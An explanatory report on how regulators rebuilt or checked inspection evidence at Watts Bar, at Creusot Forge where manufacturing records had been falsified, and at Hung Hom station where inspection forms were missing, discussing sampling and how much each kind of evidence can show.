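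A January 1995 NRC report shows how the agency rebuilt its inspection record for five procedures on welding and radiography. The inspector spent nine days on the inspection in December 1994.

| Procedure | Earlier reports used | Checks still open | How the inspector closed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe welding | 18 | 8 | Procedures, records, interviews and an earlier recheck of radiographs |
| Structural welding | 8 | 15 | Mostly procedures and test records |
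| Radiography | 11 | 2 | Neither applied, because TVA had not digitised any film |
| Reactor vessel internals welding | 0 | All | Direct inspection of new welds |
| General weld checklist | 9 | None listed | Reports already used for pipe welding |

The evidence the inspector used to close the gaps varied widely in strength. One open check on pipe welding concerned backgouging, in which a welder cuts into the back of a weld to reach sound metal before welding the second side. TVA's welding engineer said that nobody had done this on the pipes since the start of 1986. The inspector closed the check because a complete recheck of the radiographs for the two most important classes of pipe would have shown any resulting flaws. The recheck is a sensible substitute, but it does not cover the third class of pipe.

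Another check required TVA to have a preventive maintenance programme for its welding equipment. TVA had none, but its quality control staff checked the machines' voltage and current five times a week, and the inspector accepted these checks instead after reading two years of the staff's reports. For structural welding, the inspector could not observe the use of shielding gas, which protects hot metal from the air, and instead counted an observation of its use on a different type of job.

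The procedure also suggested reviewing the records of 30 welds in each of three classes of pipe. Earlier inspectors had covered 15, 16 and 7, so this inspector added 15, 14 and 23 to bring each class to 30. If 30 randomly chosen records are all in order, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 9.5 per cent of the records in that class are faulty. But 13 of the added records in the third class have almost identical numbers, which suggests that they came from one stretch of piping. The inspector therefore learned less about that class than 30 scattered records would have shown.

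### The one procedure with no earlier inspections

The inspector found no NRC inspections since 1985 of welding on the reactor vessel's internal parts. During the visit, TVA happened to begin adding small locking welds to the guide funnels on 57 control rod drives. The inspector checked the preparation of six welds, watched the welding of two and declared the inspection procedure complete.

During this work, a quality control examiner looked over the prepared metal, told the welder to go ahead, and got ready to leave without signing the inspection record. TVA's rules required the inspection to be complete before work went on. When challenged, the examiner said the procedure allowed verbal approval, then conceded that it did not specifically allow it. The examiner had left the required checklist behind and planned to do the paperwork later. The NRC inspector thought the welder had waited for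 the signature only because of the challenge, and worried that others on the night shift might be taking the same shortcut.

If nobody had been watching, the examiner could have signed the form afterwards, and someone reading it ten years later could not have told it from a form signed on time. The inspector also found seven batches of bare welding wire in storage without the required identification at both ends, though the wire ready for issue was correctly marked.

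Inspecting the new welds was a convenient way to finish the procedure, but it provided little evidence about earlier work on the vessel's internals. The new welds did not carry structural loads, and each needed only a single pass, so several checks meant for more complicated welding did not apply. The inspection was better evidence of how TVA controlled welding in December 1994.

### TVA's corrections as evidence

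The NRC also examined TVA's corrective programmes before relying on them. Its inspectors reviewed the cable work when it was about 75 per cent complete. They found violations and judged that TVA had been "less than effective" in carrying out its approved plan for supporting cables in vertical runs. They accepted the corrections after further inspections.

In a December 1995 report, the NRC described its final checks on the cables, including its review of TVA's calculations of whether power cables might overheat. Some cables had failed the first calculation and passed a second one that used less cautious assumptions. For example, TVA could ignore the heat trapped by a tray cover if the cover was less than six feet long. The inspector went to the trays and confirmed the covers' lengths.

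One cable fed a heater that removes hydrogen after an accident. TVA had approved the cable by assuming that its conduit was not grouped with others in the usual way. The inspector noticed that the calculation cited no document for this assumption, and TVA's engineers found they could not support it. They recalculated with a load of 60 kilowatts, the maximum in routine tests, instead of the heater's full 75. TVA expected the heater to draw only 48 kilowatts in an accident. The inspector accepted the new calculation.

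The inspector compared the inputs with the hardware and made TVA replace an assumption that failed, which was a much stronger use of the licensee's evidence than checking a closure form for a signature. But most of the cables described in the report had already failed TVA's first calculation. Examining them made sense because they had the least margin, though it made it harder to find a mistake that had let a cable pass the first time.

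The NRC issued a low-power licence for Unit 1 on 9 November 1995. Luis Reyes, who had worked on getting the unit licensed, later called its first year of operation "incredible". That is encouraging evidence about the systems in daily use, but weaker evidence about emergency equipment, which may never be needed in a good year.

### Manual Chapter 2517 and the second reconstitution

TVA had stopped building Unit 2 in the mid-1980s with the main structures and the reactor coolant piping in place. When it told the NRC in August 2007 that it would resume, the NRC had a substantial number of old inspections of the unit but no finished programme. Manual Chapter 2517 set out three phases:

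1. Inspectors compared old reports with each procedure in Manual Chapter 2512 to find out which requirements they had already met.
2. They decided what else to inspect. This depended on the gaps and on old allegations, unresolved findings, new work, later NRC notices to the industry, and problems at Unit 1 since it had started running.
3. They scheduled the remaining inspections and tracked them to completion.

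If the old evidence was inadequate and nobody could repeat the inspection, regional managers were to decide case by case on another way to show that TVA had met the requirement. This was probably unavoidable for buried work, but the chapter set no minimum for what the other evidence had to show.

To make the comparison possible, the NRC reissued its old procedures unchanged. Those in its *Change Notice 07-032* (2007) date from 1982 to 1987. Using them, the new inspectors checked for the same things as the old ones, while the second phase was supposed to cover anything the industry had learned since.

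The inspectors finished the reconstitution in April 2009. According to the NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant Unit 2 Construction Lessons Learned* (2017), they counted a sample as incomplete whenever the old report was unclear. Some reports did not identify which of the two reactors a component belonged to. Others lacked enough detail to show that the inspector had done each step, or covered only part of a system that the two reactors shared. Counting these as gaps took extra inspection time, but it was the right choice because mistakenly crediting an old inspection would have meant skipping one that was needed.

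Another gap concerned TVA's corrective programmes. At a July 2009 meeting (NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Plant Operations and Fire Protection Subcommittee*, 2009), deputy regional administrator Loren Plisco explained that the NRC had often approved a programme but inspected only its use at Unit 1. The approval showed that the plan was reasonable, but not that TVA had carried it out at Unit 2, and in some cases TVA had not yet done so.

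The NRC budgeted the equivalent of ten full-time staff for the 60 months that TVA expected construction to take. Plisco said that posting a resident inspector put 1,200 inspection hours at the site, presumably per year, whether or not there was that much work to inspect. The three residents would thus supply 3,600 hours a year, more than four times what Hendrie had expected per reactor in 1978. Because that total would include any time inspectors spent waiting for work to start, it also matters what they saw during those hours.

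### Twenty years in storage

An old inspection report is most useful for facts that don't change over time. If an inspector measured the spacing of reinforcing steel before a concrete pour in 1980, the spacing will be the same in 2010 unless someone has cut into the wall. But the report supports a conclusion about the rest of the wall only if the bars the inspector measured were representative.

Radiographs preserve evidence even better, as the rereading at Seabrook showed. The NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant Unit 2* (2008) describes a review of old radiographs of safety-related pipe welds, all of which met the code. The radiographs were evidence of the welds' condition when they were taken, but could not show whether a pipe had corroded since.

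The same inspection found that TVA had stopped preventive maintenance on many components, including most of the safety-related ones, to save money. The equipment looked in good physical condition, and most of the covers that kept dirt out were still in place, but TVA had no defined process for deciding how to restore it. TVA was allowed to stop maintenance if it changed its quality assurance programme to reflect this, but it would later have to replace the equipment or justify using it.

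Good outward condition can be misleading. Power Magazine describes two auxiliary feedwater pumps that corroded inside without ever having run, because contaminated water had stayed in them after flushing. An inspector could accurately report that such a pump was correctly installed, and the pump might still fail.

TVA decided to replace most of the doubtful equipment. For example, it planned to buy more than 60 new actuators, the devices that open and close valves, to cover every safety-related valve that had one. Replacing a part largely removes the need to rely on an old inspection of it. TVA could not sensibly replace all the concrete and piping, so it had to identify how they might have deteriorated and take measurements, such as the remaining thickness of the pipe walls.

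Cables were harder to check. Workers may have damaged the insulation in the 1980s by pulling cables too hard or bending them too sharply. Jack Sieber, who chaired the 2009 meeting, said that no physical inspection could reveal this afterwards, so the choice was to "do it right or do it over". Reyes replied that TVA had tested cables at Unit 1, including by putting water in the conduits to check the insulation, and would repeat some of the work at Unit 2. An electrical test can find damage that an inspector cannot see, but a report that a cable followed the correct route does not show whether it was pulled too hard or bent too sharply. TVA planned to replace a significant amount of cable at Unit 2, though less than at Unit 1.

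### When the requirements have changed

An inspector in 1980 could judge work only by the rules of the time, but the inspector's report can still be useful for licensing because a plant usually keeps its "code of record", the edition of each engineering code to which its owner committed. TVA's list for Unit 2 included the 1963 edition of the concrete building code. An old report can therefore show that a wall met the edition that applies to it, without showing that the wall would meet a modern one.

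The code edition fixed for a plant can also be stricter than later ones. During the 1994 review at Unit 1, the inspector found a welding procedure that allowed types of steel not listed in the plant's code of record. TVA's engineers replied that the next edition permitted equivalent materials, and that they had interpreted their own specification as allowing later editions. That interpretation was already at issue in a violation that the NRC had left open since 1986. TVA found a test record that covered the steel and revised the procedure, so the problem was more with how TVA controlled which code requirements it applied than with the steel itself.

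Old inspection reports don't help with requirements that had no earlier counterpart. In June 2015, for example, TVA announced that Watts Bar had become the first American plant to complete the inspection process for a safety programme adopted after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Inspectors in the 1980s could not have checked such requirements, so Manual Chapter 2517 added later NRC notices to the list of things to inspect.

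### What worked, and what nobody measured

The 2017 review credited much of the success at Unit 2 to people who remembered the site. Inspectors who had worked on Unit 1 and on TVA's Browns Ferry plant helped write the new instructions, which then needed few revisions. The staff could start from detailed files on old open items. After 2008, inspectors also recorded each step and substep they completed, so that the NRC could still follow its progress when the project ran late.

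The early organisation worked less well. Separate NRC groups assigned inspections and kept their own lists of open items until the agency put one branch in charge of both. TVA's construction schedules did not show the specific field work inspectors wanted to see, so resident inspectors spent time checking the schedules in person. The NRC also started with too few inspectors qualified to watch testing and had little guidance on tests of individual components. It assessed TVA's readiness to operate while several safety-related systems were still unfinished, then inspected further after TVA's operating staff took over those systems.

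The reviewers were NRC staff, and at least one, Tomy Nazario, had been a resident inspector at Unit 2. They were well placed to know what had gone wrong in the office, but they were partly judging their own work. They also did not test the reconstitution, for example by reinspecting items that inspectors had credited from old reports. A small random sample would have given some idea of how often the credit was mistaken.

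A procedure can also remain in force without being used. In 2008 the NRC reactivated an instruction for regional team inspections at Unit 2, and in 2017 it deleted the instruction, noting that nobody had written an inspection report under it. Teams did inspect the site under other procedures, so the work may still have been done. By then the NRC had built a database for its newer reactor projects that could record which steps inspectors had completed, but the 2017 reviewers wrote that it was still unclear how to determine whether those inspections had met the intent of the steps.

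## Creusot Forge: manufacturing records that were false

The NRC's review at Watts Bar assumed that the old inspection reports, however vague, were honest. At Creusot Forge, a plant in Burgundy that made some of the largest steel parts in French reactors, staff had for decades withheld some bad results and shown customers and the regulator files that indicated no problem. The plant belonged to Areva NP, now Framatome, and its French customer was Électricité de France (EDF), the licensee of the country's power reactors. The regulator was the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), which merged into a larger body, ASNR, in January 2025.

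### What a forging's file contains

A large forging starts as an ingot that can weigh 160 tonnes. As the steel cools, carbon moves into the part that is still liquid, so the last metal to solidify contains the most carbon. Too much carbon makes steel less tough, so cracks spread through it more easily. Carbon and impurities collect at the top of the ingot, so the forge cuts the top off and shapes the rest into a part such as the shell of a steam generator, the 20-metre heat exchanger between the reactor's two water circuits.

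The manufacturing file follows the part through the plant. It contains a route sheet naming the procedure for each operation, the steel's chemical composition, reports of mechanical tests on samples, and a record of details such as how much of the ingot the forge cut off. One of the tests measures the energy, in joules, needed to break a notched sample. If a result missed a requirement, the forge was supposed to declare the deviation so that others could assess it.

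Le Déaut and Sido (2017), in *La sûreté des équipements sous pression nucléaires*, published the transcript of a parliamentary hearing where Areva NP, EDF and ASN explained what had happened instead. Rémy Catteau, ASN's director for pressure equipment, compared what the forge knew with what it had reported for two steam generators:

| Part | What the forge measured or did | What the file sent to ASN stated | Requirement |
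|---|---|---|---|
| Gravelines 5, energy to break three samples | 42, 42 and 165 joules | 98, 120 and 165 joules | At least 60 joules |
| Flamanville 3, share of the ingot cut off | 10% | 23% | 22% |

In a third case, at Fessenheim 2, a deviation sheet for a steam generator recorded that the forge could not crop the ingot because the shell would then be too short, and listed the solution as continuing production. ASN approved the steam generator in 2012.

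Staff had marked many of the internal documents with a double line in the margin, which meant that the forge had not reported the deviation to anyone outside. Catteau said that some of the marked files contained no deviation, and Areva NP's chief executive, Bernard Fontana, attributed many of the others to a lack of rigour. But in a few, someone had written different values on the documents used to accept the part than on the internal ones.

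### How the practice surfaced

Older French rules required mechanical tests only in designated parts of a forging. A newer rule, which Areva and EDF applied early to the Flamanville 3 reactor, required the steel to be tough enough everywhere. In 2014 Areva found that steel from one part of the reactor vessel had a toughness below 60 joules because it contained too much carbon. The old rules would not have required tests in that part.

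EDF's materials laboratory had meanwhile run its own tensile tests, which pull samples until they break, on equipment from Creusot, and some of the results raised questions. In early 2015 irregularities also emerged in how the forge's laboratory used its tensile-testing machines. Areva hired an inspection company, Lloyd's Register Apave, to audit the plant. According to De Clercq, a Reuters reporter, the inspectors could not reach an overall conclusion about work done before 2010.

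ASN (2016) called this review "relatively superficial". It had asked Areva to go back to at least 2004, when the forge made its first parts for Flamanville 3. This time the auditors examined the manufacturing files and found conflicting documents for the same test on the same part. On 25 April 2016 Areva told ASN that it had found irregularities in about 400 parts made since 1965, about 50 of which seemed to be in service in French plants. The Paris prosecutor opened an investigation that December.

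The investigation therefore began with measurements of steel. EDF later reread the files for the top and bottom of the Flamanville 3 vessel and found no irregularities, although both parts contained too much carbon. This was because nobody had been required to test the steel where the carbon was too high.

### Why years of inspection had missed it

ASN already knew that the forge had quality problems. Nuclear Engineering International reports that ASN wrote to EDF in December 2005 about manufacturing irregularities and urged the company to monitor the forge closely. ASN's *Manufacturing quality at Creusot Forge* (2017) lists 49 inspections at Le Creusot since 2005, though some came after the discovery. But inspectors don't learn about hidden deviations by finding declared ones, and regular declarations may even suggest to them that the forge's reporting works.

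Dominique Minière, who ran EDF's nuclear fleet, told the hearing that the company's surveillance of manufacturing could clearly be improved. In a letter following an inspection, *Contrôle de la fabrication des équipements sous pression nucléaires (ESPN)* (2017), ASN complained that some causes of the irregularities, and of the failure to detect them, lay elsewhere in Areva NP, and that Areva's own explanation covered these only briefly.

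Areva eventually counted 283 marked files among roughly 6,000 nuclear files, or nearly 5 per cent. An inspector who pulled 62 nuclear files at random from the forge's archive would have had a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one with the double line. But the inspector would have had to request the forge's internal papers rather than the copies it sent out, and then ask what the line meant.

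### Six thousand files

Areva began with a quick search for the double lines. It checked more than 9,000 files, including work for other industries, and found the mark in 430, of which 283 were nuclear. In July 2016 it sampled files without the mark and found similar deviations. That summer EDF reread the files for the new steam generators it was about to install at Gravelines 5 and found a major irregularity in a file without the mark. Because unmarked files could not be assumed sound, Areva decided to have every nuclear file read in full.

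EDF and Areva assessed each irregularity first, then ASN assessed it with IRSN, the state's technical institute for nuclear safety. According to ASN's *Areva NP’s Creusot Forge Plant*, the count had reached 87 irregularities on operating reactors, 20 on equipment for Flamanville 3, one on the Gravelines steam generator and four on transport packagings. ASN started with the 23 cases that could matter most for safety and cleared 21. Of the remaining two, it was still assessing one at Bugey 4. The other was the Fessenheim 2 shell, for which ASN suspended the steam generator's test certificate, keeping the reactor shut. Gravelines 5 also stayed shut while EDF waited for a replacement steam generator.

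More reactors stopped because of concerns about their steel rather than false records. Like the search for false records, the search for this problem began with the Flamanville vessel. Twelve reactors had steam generator bases made by JCFC, a Japanese forge, and inspectors found or suspected even more excess carbon in these bases than in the Flamanville vessel. EDF checked seven of the reactors during planned shutdowns, and in October 2016 ASN ordered checks on the other five within three months.

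By September 2017 the full review had found 601 deviations on the first twelve reactors, compared with 89 irregularities on all operating reactors in the 2016 investigation. ASN's *Review of manufacturing files for components produced on the Le Creusot sites* (2017) explains that the full review counted any departure from the forge's internal rules, the contract or the regulations of the time, so the two figures are not directly comparable and not all 601 deviations were falsifications. ASN would not let a reactor restart after refuelling until it had analysed the results for that reactor. It expected the review to last until the end of 2018.

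Reviewers reading the files could detect a false entry only if it conflicted with something else, usually a true figure that the forge had kept. If a technician had invented a value at the test machine, the files might contain nothing that contradicted it. Areva addressed part of this problem by repeating nearly 4,000 of the tensile tests.

### Finding out whether a part is sound

A false record removes the evidence that a part is good without proving that it is bad. Thierry Charles, IRSN's deputy director-general, told the hearing that judging the risk of a sudden fracture required three things: the loads on the part in normal use and in accidents, the flaws in it, and the properties of the steel. A standard formula in fracture mechanics shows how they combine. For a simple crack of depth *a* under a stress σ, the force driving the crack is

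*K* = *Y*σ√(π*a*)

where *Y* depends on the shape of the part and the crack. The crack starts to spread when *K* reaches the steel's toughness. Because *K* grows with the square root of the depth, steel that is 20 per cent less tough can tolerate a crack only 64 per cent as deep under the same stress.

Engineers can calculate the loads on a part and search it for flaws without damaging it, but measuring its toughness requires cutting out a sample, which nobody can do to a steam generator that has to go back into service. EDF and Areva therefore made or set aside "sacrificial" parts, similar enough to stand in for the doubtful ones, and cut those up. They ran more than 1,600 mechanical tests on three such parts for the Flamanville 3 vessel. For Fessenheim 2, Areva cast new shells at Creusot to reproduce the effect of cutting off too little of the ingot. Minière said in October 2016 that the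 first shell showed no notable loss of toughness. ASN lifted the certificate's suspension in March 2018.

A sacrificial part is good evidence only if it matches the original, and the forge whose records were in doubt made some of these parts. In June 2017, ASN carried out a pre-announced inspection of EDF's supervision of the forge while an ingot was being forged for similar tests on steam generator bases (ASN, *Affaire des fonds primaires ségrégés de générateurs de vapeur de réacteurs*, 2017).

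Most of the irregularities never led to tests of this kind. By May 2016, within weeks of learning about them, EDF had concluded that 87 of the 88 it then counted did not threaten safety. Its own laboratory and design offices checked Areva's assessments. These assessments took the forge's internal figures as true. That was reasonable for the figures the forge had hidden, since nobody had a motive to invent a worse result than the real one, but it was less safe to assume that everything else in the same file was correct.

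### Checks that can catch a false entry

If an Areva engineer, an EDF engineer and an ASN inspector all read the Gravelines 5 test report, each would see 98, 120 and 165 joules and correctly conclude that the figures meet the 60-joule minimum. As with the missed weld defects in the earlier example, having more people read the same report would not help, unless the person who falsified it left an inconsistency.

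An auditor can instead compare the report with the data it came from. Comparing the forge's archived test report with the version for ASN revealed the discrepancy in the Gravelines figures. EDF and Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, made similar checks for the Sizewell B reactor. In June 2016, Areva had said that its review of historical records did not implicate Sizewell's parts, but it had not yet found the problems in unmarked files. ONR (2016) reported in November that EDF had sent specialists to Le Creusot to compare every file for Sizewell's forgings with EDF's own records. ONR then sent its own specialists to check a sample. Neither found anything that challenged the reactor's continued safe operation.

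This comparison costs little, but it works only if the true figure survives. A forge that had destroyed its internal copies would have passed. Measuring the metal again avoids that weakness, as EDF's laboratory showed, although it costs more and requires a piece of the part or access to it. The regulator also has to choose which parts to measure and keep the choice secret until the day of the measurement, because a forge that knows which sample an outsider will test can take extra care with it. Making a visit unannounced helps little if the inspectors spend it reading files.

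Auditors also interviewed current and former employees to confirm and clarify what had happened at the forge. The practice had lasted for decades, so many people must have known enough to explain it to an inspector. A regulator can learn from them only if they know whom to tell and trust it to protect them.

### What the regulator changed

ASN began to rethink its inspection methods in 2016. In 2018 it reminded licensees and the main manufacturers that falsification counts as a deviation under the rules for nuclear installations, so they must prevent it, look for it and deal with it. That November it opened an online portal for reporting irregularities. ASN keeps the identity of anyone who uses the portal confidential. Only a judicial authority could demand a name, and none has so far.

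ASNR's *Le contrôle des activités nucléaires et des expositions aux rayonnements ionisants* (2026) describes the checks that inspectors now make. They look at source data behind the records of tests and inspections, and they verify whether a person who signed for a job on a given date was actually there. ASNR carried out more than 120 inspections in 2025 that looked for fraud, followed up known cases or warned suppliers about the risk. It also counts the cases it examines each year:

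| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 13 | 24 | 43 | 104 | 120 |
| In the operation of facilities | 6 | 10 | 22 | 76 | 66 |
| In manufacturing | 7 | 13 | 16 | 16 | 36 |

The totals include suspected cases and some that ASNR later cleared. ASNR attributes the increase since 2023 to better detection by EDF and other licensees, its own inspections and more publicity for the portal. This is plausible, but the totals would also rise if fraud became more common. ASNR calls the 2025 total stable, although the number of manufacturing cases more than doubled that year.

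Of the 120 cases in 2025, 71 were confined to one facility. Some involved people who had signed for work in a radiation-controlled area they had not entered. Another 32 concerned suppliers and included hidden weld repairs and technical checks falsely recorded as done. Ten involved areas such as the work of approved or certified bodies, whose certificates others use as independent evidence.

ASNR also received 89 reports from individuals in 2025, about a fifth of which concerned major nuclear installations. Twelve have led or will lead to checks during inspections. ASNR referred one case to a prosecutor that year, and it began with a tip-off.

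In 2024 and 2025 inspectors visited every major nuclear installation to see how it was organised to prevent and handle fraud, and interviewed people from managers to workers. ASNR found much better procedures, training and detection by the end of the campaign, but uneven attention to weak warning signs. ASNR's *Bilan du contrôle ASN 2024* (2025) reported that staff at the fuel company Orano's plants were applying the planned arrangements. These findings show that anti-fraud systems exist and that people use them, but not what share of false records the systems catch. ASNR could estimate that share by retesting randomly chosen parts and comparing the results with the files.

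Reform at the forge took time. Voříšek (2017) reports in *Areva's problems are not over; Le Creusot inspection went poorly* that British inspectors found correction fluid still in use on documents there after a ban. By late 2017 the inspectors were broadly satisfied with the forge's new arrangements. But ONR's *Chief Nuclear Inspector’s Inspection of NNB GenCo Ltd.’s Supply Chain Management Arrangements* (2018) reported that the licensee building Hinkley Point C, which was buying major parts from Creusot, could not show that it had passed all the key lessons on to its other main contractors. In 2026, ASNR inspectors sampled how Framatome had handled particular events and told the company to strengthen its internal process for detecting possible irregularities.

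## Hung Hom station: missing inspection forms and opening up the concrete

Investigators at Creusot Forge could compare false records with true ones that the forge had kept, but many of the inspection records for Hung Hom station in Hong Kong did not exist. By the time anyone looked for them, the work was inside concrete slabs two and three metres thick, so the railway company had to open up the concrete in the finished station to find out what its contractor had built.

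The station extension was part of the Shatin to Central Link, a railway costing more than HK$90 billion. The Government paid for it and entrusted construction to MTR Corporation, which inspected the work of the main contractor, Leighton. One subcontractor, Fang Sheung, fixed the reinforcing steel, and another, China Technology, poured the concrete. *Final Report of Commission of Inquiry into the Construction Works* (Hartmann and Hansford, 2020) describes the Government's oversight as "check the checker". A consultant, PYPUN, monitored MTR for a fee about 2 per cent of MTR's. PYPUN understood its brief to cover cost, schedule and public safety, and never audited the inspection forms.

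### Bars, couplers and concrete

The extension is a concrete box set in the ground. Its two parallel walls are about 430 metres long and more than 20 metres apart, and an upper and a lower slab join them and carry the tracks. The builders made the walls first, with threaded steel sleeves called couplers in the inner faces. Steel fixers later screwed the slabs' reinforcing bars into these couplers and used more couplers to join each section of slab to the next. Concrete is weak in tension, so a joint under tension depends on the threads to hold the bars in place.

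A fixer needs about 30 seconds to screw in a bar if the coupler is clean and straight, but much longer if it is damaged or full of concrete dust. A standard bar had 10 or 11 threads, and the manufacturer, BOSA, allowed at most two to show outside the coupler. Inspectors therefore had to count the exposed threads before the pour, working below ground in artificial light. A visual inspection would not reveal whether someone had cut off part of the thread and inserted the rest.

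### The missing forms

MTR's procedure required a form called a RISC (Request for Inspection, Survey and Check). Work had to stop at certain hold points, including one when the steel was in place and another just before the pour. Leighton submitted the form to ask for an inspection, and staff from both companies signed it when they were satisfied, which made it the inspection record.

In *Interim Report of Commission of Inquiry into the Construction Works* (2019), Hartmann and Hansford say they learned on the last day of their hearings about the station box that many construction records were missing for the tunnels and train sidings next to it. By July 2019 MTR had found these forms:

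| Area | Steel inspection | Pre-pour inspection |
|---|---|---|
| North tunnels | 21 of 64 (33%) | 13 of 59 (22%) |
| South tunnels | 23 of 42 (55%) | 27 of 44 (61%) |
| Sidings | 287 of 659 (44%) | 344 of 611 (56%) |

Of the 1,479 forms, 764 (52 per cent) were missing. Some may have been lost, but Leighton's engineers had never filled in a large share of them. One engineer, Jeff Lii, testified that the form required a three-colour photocopier and was hard to correct. Engineers began phoning MTR or sending WhatsApp messages when work was ready for inspection. MTR's staff inspected it on the promise of a form later, partly because they wanted to be cooperative. Some forms arrived in large batches long after the inspections, and MTR's inspectors had to complete them from notes and photographs.

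MTR's construction manager, Kit Chan, knew about the backlog by May 2015 and proposed a register of missing forms, but did not refuse to inspect work without a form. Leighton's project director testified that a refusal would have made the company put more people on the job. This is believable because Leighton needed the inspection before it could pour concrete, and once it could get the inspection without the form, it had no deadline for completing the form.

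Even a complete set of forms would have provided little evidence about the couplers, because the forms for the upper slab recorded an inspection of only the top layer of steel. Louis Kwan, an MTR engineer who inspected that steel, said he was not formally assigned to check couplers. Kobe Wong, the MTR inspector responsible for them under the supervision plan, said a superior had told him to leave them to the engineers. MTR's general manager nevertheless testified that the team had checked every coupler connection.

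The Buildings Department had asked for much more: a checklist entry for every coupler, continuous supervision by Leighton, and MTR supervision of at least 20 per cent of the connections. Leighton later argued that this plan applied only to the walls, and its quality manager could not remember the plan. Staff had kept detailed logs of the couplers in the walls, but the practice lapsed when work moved to the upper slab.

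In June 2018, under pressure from the press reports, MTR told the Government that about 23,500 couplers joined the upper slab to the walls and that the inspection records showed no anomalies. Many of those couplers did not exist, because builders had cut down the top of much of the east wall and run continuous bars through it. Staff had compiled checklists from photographs and other secondary information, and these certified the nonexistent couplers as correctly installed. MTR's checklists were signed and dated February 2017, more than a year too early, although they were marked as retrospective in a note at the foot. Leighton's versions were unsigned and had no such note, and their dates appeared to match the original RISC forms. The people who compiled the checklists seem to have assumed that the station matched the drawings, which an inspection is supposed to check.

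### Photographs, diaries and memory

Some witnesses argued that the missing forms did not affect safety because other evidence could replace them. Audits had confirmed nearly all the essential inspections in the tunnels, though not in the sidings, by combining the surviving forms with photographs, site diaries and WhatsApp messages. A dated photograph can show that steel was in place before the concrete was poured, and a message can show that an engineer asked for an inspection. But neither shows that the inspector looked at the couplers and found them acceptable.

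At three of the four joints in the north tunnels, Leighton had to connect its steel to couplers that a neighbouring contractor had installed. The fourth lay entirely within Leighton's own work. The neighbour's couplers had tapered threads, but Leighton ordered bars with parallel threads, which would go in only two or three turns. One joint leaked within about two weeks of completion. When Leighton broke open the joints in early 2018, it found bars that were not properly connected, including some on its own side, where the threads matched.

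No RISC forms existed for the original work on these joints, so the commissioners had to ask who had inspected them. Henry Lai, Leighton's engineer, was sure he had inspected them with Chris Chan of MTR. Chan denied this and named two colleagues, Kappa Kang and Tony Tang. Tang said it must have been Chan or Kang, and Kang could not remember. The commissioners concluded that any inspections must have been perfunctory. A signed form would have identified the inspector, but it would not have prevented the leak unless someone had also looked carefully at the threads.

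Photographs were also of limited use for the shear links, the vertical bars that tie the top and bottom layers of steel together. The commissioners saw pictures that clearly showed the links, but they could not tell whether the pictures were of the same parts of the slab where the concrete was later opened up and no correctly installed links were found.

About 4,000 tonnes of steel bars, or 7 per cent of deliveries, missed a required laboratory test, but other documents were a good substitute for judging the steel's quality. Every batch the laboratory tested passed, and the manufacturers had tested all the steel to essentially the same criteria. The tests were missed because Leighton and MTR communicated poorly about deliveries, so there was no reason to expect the untested bars to be worse.

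### How many bars had workers cut?

The public allegations came mainly from Jason Poon, China Technology's managing director, who was in a payment dispute with Leighton. Poon said that he and his employees had seen workers cutting threads off bars in 2015. In a 2017 email, he estimated that more than 30,000 couplers were damaged or badly installed. At the inquiry, he estimated that about 5 per cent of the bars had been cut. He said he had destroyed his photographic archive at Leighton's request, but Leighton denied asking him to.

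One surviving photograph from September 2015 shows a worker cutting a threaded bar. It appeared to match what Poon had described, but Don McQuillan, the Commission's structural engineer, enlarged it and showed that the worker was trimming a long-threaded bar, with about 20 threads, to the standard length. A bar trimmed this way can still fill its coupler.

Leighton had investigated Poon's complaint in January 2017, allowing one week for the work. It reviewed its installation procedures but did not examine the steel or contact Poon. MTR's review the following month also relied on procedures. It concluded that the upper slab's couplers complied with the quality rules, although its author understood that some of the records were missing.

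Supervisors and inspectors had found at least eight cut bars between September and December 2015. Five were discovered after an MTR inspector noticed two severed lengths of thread on the floor near a cutting machine. Workers from Leighton and Fang Sheung repaired the bars, but only this incident led to a nonconformance report, so other inspectors had little warning of what to look for.

### Opening up the slabs

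In December 2018 MTR proposed what it called a holistic assessment of the station box, and the Government agreed. It had these main steps:

1. Engineers compared the construction records with the drawings and identified places where the records did not establish how the upper slab met the walls.
2. Workers opened 24 such connections. At eight of them, the steel differed from the contractor's drawings of what it had built.
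3. To test workmanship, the team randomly chose 28 places on each slab, enough to expose at least 84 couplers per slab.
4. At each coupler, the team counted the exposed threads and measured how far the bar went in. It mostly used phased array ultrasonic testing, in which a probe sends sound into the steel and locates the end of the bar from the echoes.
5. Engineers reviewed the records of the walls, found them satisfactory and decided not to open the walls.
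6. They investigated voids in the concrete, gaps and shear links, and then calculated the strength of the whole structure.

A connection passed if no more than two threads showed and the bar went at least 40 millimetres into the coupler. The police also measured some of the bars directly and found serious discrepancies with the ultrasonic results. MTR and the Government then allowed for an error of 3 millimetres either way and accepted any reading of 37 or more. A reading of 37 could mean a true length from 34 to 40 millimetres, so this rule accepted borderline couplers that might have fallen short of the requirement.

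The team examined 201 couplers and got valid results for 183, of which 48, or 26 per cent, were defective. At five of the defective couplers, workers had cut the bar, though two of the cut bars were still screwed in. At another five, the bar was intact but had never been connected. The other 38 had bars in them but failed the test.

Opening up the concrete settled the argument about cutting far better than the testimony could. Five of the 183 bars sampled, or 2.7 per cent, had been cut, and the Commission concluded that workers had cut no more than 2 to 3 per cent. That figure is a best estimate, not an upper limit, because a random sample of this size with five cut bars is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6 per cent. But if workers had cut one bar in five, the team should have found about 37.

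Early results were unreliable. The South China Morning Post reported that an expert on the investigation said it had so far found no cut bars, while Yau's *Hung Hom station remains safe despite defective platform steel bars* gave an interim defect rate of 40 per cent.

Three former officials who advised the Government later estimated that the station had 700 shortened bars (3.3 per cent) and 1,900 unconnected couplers (8.9 per cent), according to the South China Morning Post. They thought the unconnected couplers should have been obvious on site. An inspector can reasonably miss a cut thread inside a coupler, but missing a bar that is not in its coupler at all is much harder to excuse.

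### From 48 defective couplers to a strength estimate

The assessors assumed that a defective coupler had no strength, even if its bar was most of the way in. To allow for sampling error, they used the highest defect rate consistent with the results at 95 per cent confidence, which was 36.6 per cent for the upper slab and 33.2 per cent for the lower one. The standard binomial calculation gives exactly these figures for 25 defects in 90 couplers and 23 in 93, which add up to the 48 defects. The engineers then reduced the assumed strength of the connections by those percentages and checked whether enough remained.

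Both assumptions are cautious. But each opening exposed more than three couplers on average, and the same steel fixer may well have installed neighbouring couplers. The sample may therefore provide less information than its size suggests, as with the adjoining pipe welds at Watts Bar.

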